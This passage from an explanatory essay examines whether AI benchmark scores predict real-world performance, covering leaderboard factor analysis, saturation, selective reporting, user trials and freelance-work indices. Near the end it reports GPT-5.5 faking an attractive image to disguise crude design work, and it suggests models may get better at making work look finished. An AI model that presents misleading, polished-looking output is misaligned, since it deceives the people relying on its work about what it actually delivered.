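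Rejecting people to avoid failures also shuts out people who would have done fine, as 35 of the 50 students who lost their places in the invented example would have. The college could instead admit all 50 and give them a remedial maths course. Without the test, it might offer the 50 places on the course to the students with the lowest high school grades and reach, say, only 4 of the 20 who would fail. To reach 15 at that rate, as it would with the test, it would need nearly 140 more places.

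Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that planners should compare better prediction with alternatives of this kind, such as helping more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies this idea to finding the people in greatest need. It divides the benefit of slightly more screening capacity by the benefit of slightly better prediction. If the ratio is well below 1, better prediction is the better investment unless it costs much more. In the example, the college would probably do better to buy the test, because 140 places on a remedial course cost far more than a maths test for 1,000 students.

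## Benchmark scores compared with other benchmarks and with models' earlier records

A college thinking of buying a maths test already has its applicants' grades. Similarly, someone choosing an AI model already knows when the model came out, who made it, sometimes how large it is, and how it did on a dozen older benchmarks. A new benchmark score helps only if it adds useful information to that record.

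Leaderboards publish scores for hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, so researchers can check how much of a score they could have predicted without running the test. Most of it seems to be predictable. But these studies only compare benchmarks with each other. If every benchmark rewarded the same exam technique, they would all agree without predicting what a model does when people use it, so agreement among benchmarks is not evidence about deployed behaviour.

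### One general factor

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's scores on mental tests more than a century ago. They describe it using *factor analysis*, a method of looking for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would produce the correlations between scores.

Suppose that scores on maths and coding benchmarks correlate at 0.72, maths and science at 0.63, and coding and science at 0.56. A single factor could produce all three figures if it correlated at 0.9 with maths, 0.8 with coding and 0.7 with science, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. These correlations don't show what the factor is. It could be something like general intelligence, or it could just reflect developers improving all three skills at the same time.

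David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported such a factor in 2024, using the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, as Zhu recounts in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the usual measure of its size.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined the role of model size in scores on 19 OpenLLM Leaderboard tasks. One factor made up 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size would predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but models of the same size still differ in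 general strength.

Most developers of leading models no longer publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release date instead. The data, as of 6 July 2026, came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every model on its leaderboard through the same tests. After dropping models and benchmarks with too few scores, Zhu had twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations (one model with two reasoning settings counts as two). Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those 96.

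Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks "economic" because they imitate paid work. GDPval compares models' answers to professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 covers command-line work, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking have a model use software tools to deal with a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions.

The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variation the twelve benchmarks share). This was about 65% of their total variation, which also includes random error and variation specific to individual benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor (R² = 0.505).

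The 74.5% figure is a little less reliable than it looks. The rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only one factor, and a single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition. Zhu therefore calculated the share from a three-factor version that no rule had selected. Other researchers, using other rules, have found three factors or eight. But one factor dominates largely regardless of these choices. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share rose to 90%.

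Zhu also removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so it is unclear how much of the factor is due to the trend. Zhu adds that the trend reflects real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

When a leaderboard ranks a model from January above one from the previous June, a buyer may learn little more from the ranking than which model is newer. A benchmark is more likely to add useful information when the buyer is choosing between two models from the same month, since release date can't help with that choice.

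### Predicting a score without running the test

Zhu next tested how well other information predicts a model's score on an economic benchmark. Zhu hid one economic benchmark, fitted a forecast on four-fifths of the models, and predicted the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu rotated the groups until every model had a prediction, then repeated the process for the other three economic benchmarks. The errors below are in standard deviations of the hidden scores.

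| What the forecast uses | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 45.9% | 0.74 |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77.1% | 0.47 |
| First factor of the other eleven | 11.0% | 0.95 |
| Three factors of the other eleven | 80.8% | 0.43 |
| Three factors plus details of the model | 80.0% | 0.44 |

Release timing and scale alone account for 46% of the variation, while high school GPA accounted for under 5% of the variation in first-year grades at the Ivy-Plus colleges. This comparison makes the AI forecast look better than it is, because the models on a leaderboard differ far more than the students at an elite college. Still, anyone who presents a new benchmark as a good predictor should have to show that it beats a forecast based on the release date.

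The average of a model's scores on the other benchmarks is a much better predictor than its earlier record, with an R² about 31 percentage points higher. Adding details of the model to a forecast that already includes the other benchmarks does not improve it. Benchmark scores therefore contain a lot of information that the earlier record lacks, and they already reflect most of what the record could add.

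Three factors predict slightly better than a plain average. They reduce the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the average. The improvement appears only with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, using three factors increased the error by about 0.2. The tree methods also fitted the data less well overall, perhaps because 96 models are too few for them. The small improvement may well be real, then, but it would rarely change anyone's choice of model.

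(The poor result for the first factor on its own is strange, given that it carries most of the common variance. Zhu notes that the data determine the direction of a lone factor only weakly, so its scores may be a poor summary. The plain average doesn't have this problem, and it is the one that Zhu compared with the three factors.)

#### What is left for a new benchmark to add

If the other eleven benchmarks predict 81% of the variation in an economic benchmark, about a fifth is left unpredicted. For GDPval, the unpredicted share is only 12%. Some of the unpredicted variation must be random error, because running the same test twice rarely gives exactly the same score.

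These figures probably understate what a benchmark unlike the others would add. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, the forecast could still use the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard, and when Zhu hid τ³-Banking, it could still use τ²-Bench. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a harder test, but did not run it.

A small amount of new information can also be valuable. When a forecaster adds a test to a linear forecast, R² rises by the square of the correlation between the outcome and the new part of the score. If the 12% of GDPval that the other benchmarks miss had a correlation of 0.3 with how much useful work models do, adding GDPval to a forecast of that work would raise R² by 9 percentage points. If the 12% were noise, it would add nothing. Zhu's data don't show which is the case, because the leaderboard has no column for useful work.

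The forecasts in the table are also for models much like those used to fit them, but people usually want to know about the next, better model. Kearns came closer to testing this by fitting a forecast for each of the 19 tasks on the lowest-scoring 80% of models, then predicting the scores of the top 20%. Model size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. Adding the models' other scores cut this to 1.16, still about a third higher than the error on the weaker models. Benchmarks seem to predict other benchmarks for stronger models, but less accurately than a random split of the data would suggest.

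### Whether different benchmarks measure different things

A leaderboard with separate columns for reasoning and knowledge implies that these are separate abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

If benchmarks' capability labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. This mostly wasn't so, as rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same one. Summarisation was the only capability with distinct rankings. Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often agreed weakly or not at all.

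The result for capabilities doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. Desai and colleagues' open models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest will tend to beat the smallest at everything. Two benchmarks could measure different skills and still rank such a mixed group in nearly the same order. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove this general dimension of capability. After Zhu removed the effect of release date, the twelve benchmarks separated loosely into practical work, academic knowledge and hard physics, but only in a three-factor version of the analysis that Zhu's planned rule had not selected. Differences between skills may therefore matter more among models of the same generation, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

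Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks rank models similarly partly because of how they mark answers. Some benchmarks accept only an exact match with a key, and others use a second AI model to judge the response. The researchers predicted how similarly two benchmarks rank models from whether they shared a label and whether they shared a format. When they distinguished three formats, format had about twice the effect of the label. When they distinguished only AI-judged benchmarks from the rest, format had a strong effect and the label had none. Two benchmarks with the same kind of judge may produce similar rankings because some models write in a way that the judge scores highly.

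A benchmark can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In BBQ, a test of social bias, a model might read only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then have to say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings of models by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve its bias score just by releasing a model that reasons better.

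#### How often designers check

Most benchmark designers don't investigate any of this. Bean and colleagues audited 445 benchmarks and found that 35% of the articles compared the new benchmark with others for a similar ability. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance.

About 43% of the benchmarks reused at least some data from an existing one. Reuse saves work and is sometimes sensible, but it makes agreement between benchmarks harder to interpret, because two tests that share questions will rank models similarly even if the questions are bad. Reused exam questions also keep quirks of the original exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems is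 therefore weak evidence of how it handles awkward numbers.

The audit's percentages are approximate. The researchers began with 46,114 conference papers, narrowed them using keywords and an AI model, and had experts read what remained. For 46 papers that two experts read independently, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The audit stops at 2024 and covers academic papers, so developers' internal tests could be better or worse.

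### When the leading models all score the same

Buyers mostly choose among the best few models, which an established benchmark separates worst. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.80 with some outcome across all models, but the standard deviation of scores among the leading models is only a quarter as large. The correlation among the leaders is then about 0.32, by the formula for range restriction.

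Saturation usually puts a ceiling on benchmark scores, like the one on high school grades. When the questions are too easy for every leading model, the models all score around 95% even if their abilities differ.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks and found it in 29 of them. Older benchmarks had it more often. They calculate an index from the scores of the top model (s₁) and the fifth-best (s₅), written as fractions, and the number of questions (n):

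index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by the gap that chance could easily produce, and is unrelated to the R² of a forecast. When R is near zero, the index is close to 1 and the benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

The usual calculation of random error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats a test with 400 questions as though it had only 20. If the top model scores 95% on that test and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. Dividing by the full 400 would give 0.24, which they class as low.

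In the paper's own check of this choice, counting every question barely changed how the benchmarks ranked by saturation, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class. So the finding that saturation grows with age looks fairly reliable, while the "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one setting.

The study also reports that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation. This is surprising because models can memorise public questions during training. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Benchmarks put together by experts resisted saturation better.

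Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation of a good benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated benchmark can also help identify a bad model. If every respectable model scores 95% on basic arithmetic, a new one that scores 60% has a problem that buyers would want to know about. Similarly, a placement test can help a university find the few students who can't do algebra.

#### Getting more out of an old benchmark

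Two models can solve the same problem, but one may do it far more elegantly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other groups, tries to use such differences. The researchers took tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and used an AI judge to compare pairs of correct solutions from different models for signs of ability. From these comparisons they predicted how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks.

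The prediction error was 5.3 times lower than that of a baseline without the solutions. But the baseline was weak, because it assumed that every new model was as capable as the average model of the previous half-year, and new models tend to be more capable than that. A forecast that extended the trend in capability by release date might have removed much of the difference, so the figure of 5.3 overstates what the solutions add to a model's earlier record.

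The method also failed when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. These models enter the study in its early-2025 group, and judgments based on the late-2024 group underestimated their capability. Across maths and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. The judge also often relied on the models' written reasoning, and hiding it made the errors three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many commercial developers don't release that reasoning in full.

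### Public scores and hidden tasks

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, so new tasks that they haven't seen would be a fairer test. A 2025 contest on maintaining industrial equipment, for which 149 teams registered, seems to show that public rankings don't predict rankings on such tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026), an analysis led by IBM researchers, reports a correlation of −0.13 between the order of entries by public score and their order by hidden score.

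The −0.13 comes from the 13 teams in the contest's execution track, who improved the code that carries out AI agents' plans. Most of those who registered for the contest never produced a valid entry. In the planning track, teams improved the instructions that tell the agents how to divide up a job. The correlation for the 20 teams in that track was 0.69, or 0.62 according to the paper's appendix.

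Every team also had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared different code wrapped around one model. It can't show whether a public ranking of different models would hold on new tasks.

#### How much could chance explain?

The teams' scores fell within a narrow range, and the tests were short. Each phase had 11 pass-or-fail tasks, and the 13 public scores took only five different values. A team with an even chance of passing each task would see its score vary by about 15 percentage points through luck alone.

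Suppose the teams' true pass rates had a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the hidden tasks required exactly the same skill as the public ones, the expected correlation between the two scores would be only 5² / (5² + 15²), or 0.10. With 13 teams, a result of −0.13 would not be unusual. If the true pass rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected correlation would be 0.50, and −0.13 would be more surprising. The calculation slightly exaggerates the role of luck, because some tasks were so hard or so easy that chance hardly affected the results. Still, the whole result could plausibly be explained by the teams' true pass rates being close together.

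The tasks support the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues describe the hidden tasks as coming from unseen types of equipment, yet the task lists in their appendix mostly cover the same chillers. One public task was to identify the failures of Chiller 6 that its supply temperature could reveal, and a hidden one was to identify those that temperature sensors could reveal. If the rankings really did reverse between tasks this similar, it's hard to see what new skill could have caused the reversal.

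Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use the −0.13 to argue that leaderboards should rank systems by how well their results carry over to new conditions. They give a 95% interval from about −0.64 to +0.45 and call the result "suggestive only". In their introduction, though, they conclude more boldly from the contest that overall scores don't predict what an operator would see in deployment. They later concede that they have no data linking rankings to real outcomes, such as how often operators override the system.

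They also count the −0.13 correlation as partial support for their position because it is below 0.85. A correlation below 0.85 is very easy to get, because two 11-task scores from similar teams would almost never correlate that highly, however well the underlying skill carried over.

A study they cite of six benchmarks for AI agents gives better evidence for their concern. Rank correlations between the benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Scores can also vary widely within one subject. In another study they describe, a system passed 84% of its tasks on bearings and 43% on motors. Neither result involves deployment, but the lower score on motors would matter to someone who runs them.

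Hidden tasks don't always upset a ranking. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar check on 24 entries, in which public and held-out tasks put about 94% of the pairs in the same order. (The paper gives this as a Kendall's τ of 0.88, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.) The researchers averaged over several runs, which was necessary because only 80% of single test runs gave the same verdict all three times. A public ranking can carry over very well to new tasks of the same kind when there is more testing and the entries differ more.

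### Which scores get published

Applicants to test-optional colleges tend to withhold low scores, and AI developers have more ways to do the same. They can choose which benchmarks to report, or test several versions of a model and publish only the best score.

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, so developers have many to choose from. A developer has little reason to advertise a bad result, so a reader who sees only the published scores will tend to overrate the model. Leaving out a benchmark may still be innocent, since old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them.

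Testing many versions of a model and picking the highest-rated one inflates its rating, even when every published number is reported accurately. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions on a leaderboard whose ratings have a random error of 10 points. The version with the highest rating will appear about 15 points better than it is. A rival that tests only one version gets no such advantage.

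Selective reporting by companies has caused the most argument over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that such reporting had distorted the leaderboard's comparisons, and Kearns cites their work as one reason to distrust individual benchmarks.

Private testing can help a developer find the version that people prefer. If the ten versions' true ratings also differed, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's measured rating would be about 22 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. Publishing the same score that the developer used to pick the winner therefore tends to overstate how good that version is. A leaderboard can largely fix this by discarding that score and testing the chosen version again.

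In the industrial contest, teams could make up to 50 attempts, and the organisers took each team's best public attempt forward to the hidden tasks. The average score on the planning track then fell from 54 to 43. Harder tasks may explain some of that fall, but we would expect one anyway, because a team's best attempt is usually also a lucky one. The average fell by only about one point on the execution track, where teams made fewer attempts.

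When an independent operator runs every test itself, as Artificial Analysis does, developers can't pick their favourite benchmarks, but other kinds of selection remain. Zhu warns that the leaderboard covers only models that companies chose to submit. Three of the four economic benchmarks also had scores for fewer than a quarter of Zhu's initial 548 configurations, so the results for those benchmarks describe an unusual group of models.

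Outsiders can produce some of the results that developers leave out. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, according to Desai and colleagues, and it seems to measure mostly reasoning. A test-optional college can't find out what an applicant's missing score would have been, but anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it. Desai and colleagues ran all 56 of their benchmarks using about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. They couldn't have done this for versions that developers tested privately and then discarded.

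## Capability benchmarks compared with results in real work

Zhu's leaderboard data covered twelve benchmarks but included no measure of useful work. Several research groups have tried to measure it by giving models to members of the public and to programmers, asking the people who run software projects to review AI-written code, and having human judges compare AI-made adverts and ring designs with professional ones.

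Models usually achieve much less in real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but a benchmark can misstate the level of performance and still be useful. Suppose three successive models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a coding test, and complete 20%, 25% and 30% of the coding jobs a company gives them. The test greatly overstates the share of jobs each model completes, but it ranks the models correctly and shows that they are improving. A benchmark's accuracy on level, ranking and trend therefore has to be checked separately, and a study of one model can check only the level.

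### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and asked them to imagine having symptoms drawn from ten scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they might have and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had separately decided the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

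When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that about 45% of its answers included one.

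| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss happened because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

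Users also failed to recognise good suggestions. They named a relevant condition in their final answers about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were relevant, so users chose hardly better than at random. The models made serious mistakes too. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

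Bean and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks don't predict these failures, and they are clearly right about the level of performance. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

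There is much less evidence on ranking. MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, but the researchers compared them across 30 combinations of model and scenario. This mostly tests whether a model that does well on exam questions about headaches is especially helpful to people with headaches. It is a weak test of whether a model with a higher overall score helps people more, and three models are too few to settle that. In the table, Command R+ did worst when working alone and best in conversation. But the conversation figures have margins of error of about 6 points, so its lead there could be due to chance.

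The researchers also tried replacing the human users with a second AI model that played the patient, which is a cheap way to make a test more realistic. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. Their success at choosing a course of action was weakly related to that of real users. Where simulated patients did 10 points better, GPT-4o's real users did about 3 points better.

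The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models it tested have long been superseded. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, as a doctor would, and that could close much of the gap. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users will benefit. Because the trial covered only one generation of models, it can't show whether the gap is changing over time.

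### Programmers with and without AI

The participants in the medical trial lacked the knowledge to check what a model told them. Experienced programmers can check, but checking takes time.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

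Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The researchers work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later pointed out that the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. It seems odd that a tool that can solve about half of such problems would slow a developer down.

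But even a benchmark that measured exactly how often a model succeeds would not be enough to forecast how much time it saves, because that also depends on how long people spend instructing it and checking its work. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and AI gets half of such tasks right. If instructing and checking take 20 minutes, the developer spends 20 minutes when the AI succeeds and 80 when it fails, because the task then has to be done by hand anyway. The average is 50 minutes, a saving of 17%. If instructing and checking take 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and the same AI makes the developer 17% slower. Checking probably took a long time in this trial, since the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Newcomers to a project, who take longer to do anything by hand, might have gained from the same tools.

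#### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

METR considers these results unreliable, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to take part.

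METR's trial has the same selection problem as college admissions, because METR has no timings for the tasks that developers kept out of it. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the true saving is probably larger than METR's estimate.

Even so, the estimate moved from 19% slower for the original group to 18% faster for those who returned, while benchmark scores were also rising. This is weak evidence that benchmarks tracked the direction of the trend. Neither trial compared one model with another, so the results don't show whether benchmarks rank models correctly.

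### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's code automatically by running tests on it. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a patch, and decides whether to merge it. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

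Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they clearly don't always agree with past decisions. METR allowed for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests. Maintainers would have accepted about 21% of all attempts, or about 31% after adjustment.

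Some rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't think this reveals a hard limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Still, a score of 60% would have greatly overstated the share of a project's issues that a model could resolve.

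#### Did the tests rank the models correctly?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems that METR used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 51, Claude Opus 4's on 60, GPT-5's on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 63. The models were released in the same order. Even if maintainers had agreed with the whole ranking, the study could not show that the benchmark adds anything to a forecast based on release date.

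The last three models score nearly the same on the tests, but METR reports that reviewers found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. A buyer who cared about code quality would not have learned this from the benchmark or the release date.

#### Did they track improvement?

The pass rate and the acceptance rate both rose over time. METR estimates that the acceptance rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less, but calls the evidence weak. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

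Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that passing the tests has become a weaker sign that maintainers would accept a patch. The pass rate rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted the same 55% of passing patches, the acceptance rate would have risen by only about 15 points a year. That 13-point difference is larger than the one METR found. The benchmark may have overstated the acceptance rate by a fairly steady proportion, in which case it was a reasonable guide to progress.

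#### Contamination and faulty tests

The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions come from public projects, so a model may have seen the answers during training, which researchers call *contamination*. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in August 2024 and says it was a strong signal of progress at first. But in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

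Contamination inflates benchmark scores. It can also distort the trend in scores over time, because newer models have usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include the benchmark's problems and solutions. And it can change how models rank if some developers remove test material from their training data more carefully than others.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes in a separate analysis that the tests in these benchmarks often come from projects where they were written to check one particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works just as well. METR saw little of this. In a sample of failed patches covering 27 problems, maintainers found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

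The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. According to Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5 had the top score on SWE-bench Verified as of June 2026, at 95.0%. The benchmark is now nearly saturated, and maintainers might accept a larger or smaller share of patches from newer models than they did from older ones.

### Tests built from paid work

Making a test more like a job can also bring its scores closer to real performance. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. One task asks for a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work and had been improving at a roughly steady rate.

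GDPval is still a benchmark. Someone has already decided what needs doing, written clear instructions and collected the files, and nobody will use the resulting plan on stage.

The latest version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, rates models by blind comparisons between pairs of their answers, so it measures only their relative performance. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Claude Fable 5.1 was rated 1767. On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus 5.5's 99-point lead over Fable 5.1 means that the judge would prefer its work about 64% of the time. That could be true whether both models' work is excellent or neither's is good enough to send to a client.

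Artificial Analysis also runs a coding benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that grades a model's code change on whether a maintainer would merge it. This is a sensible response to the problem METR found, although the reliability of the grades depends on the judge.

#### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures AI's level of performance on real freelance work. Epoch AI describes it as 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. A model's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good.

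The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had raised it to 15.8% by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

These figures are much lower than the scores on some other tests of paid work. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68.6% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* on long tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. The two tests cover different work and use different scoring methods. A model has no single level of performance across all paid work, so a buyer needs a test that resembles the job in question.

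The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better tools around the models as well as better models. In the newer runs, each model could operate more than 30 professional applications and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second AI agent criticised the work, and the first revised it. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Using the best tools available makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI can do at a given date.

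#### A judge that ranks well and measures badly

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an AI judge. The center adjusted the judge until its average verdict on four older models matched that of human judges, then used it on two newer models.

| Models | Automation rate from human judges | Automation rate from AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
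| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human verdicts did (rank correlation 0.90), but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three.

The AI judge also made progress look about three times as fast as it was. Between the older models and Opus 4.8, the rate rose by about 16 points according to the AI judge, but by only about 5 according to human judges. The AI judge's error grew as the models improved. At SWE-bench, the error may have been fairly steady, in which case the trend was still informative.

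The Center for AI Safety argues that judging this work properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which AI agents are still bad at. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge would have to open the underlying 3D model to see that it was crude. Better AI models may just be better at producing work that looks finished, in which case a judge who only glances at the work would overrate the best models the most.

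#### EconEvals

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) describes EconEvals, a suite designed to cover more kinds of work at lower cost. It uses some real questions that people have asked chatbots and many written by an AI model, and an AI judge marks the answers. The researchers estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

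A comparison of EconEvals and GDPval covered ten models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now superseded. The two benchmarks' rankings of the models for each occupation had an average rank correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, EconEvals matched GDPval's rankings at least as well as general capability benchmarks did, though not all the differences were statistically significant.

This is a useful saving if GDPval is itself a good guide to real work, which a comparison between two benchmarks can't show.

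Another result suggests some caution about AI-written questions. The researchers had both AI-written and real questions for 20 kinds of work, and the rankings from the two had an average correlation of 0.67. Rankings from AI-written questions about different kinds of work had a higher correlation, 0.86. So who wrote the questions seems to affect the rankings more than what work they are about, much as Desai and colleagues found with the format of a benchmark's answers.

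#### The context that tests leave out

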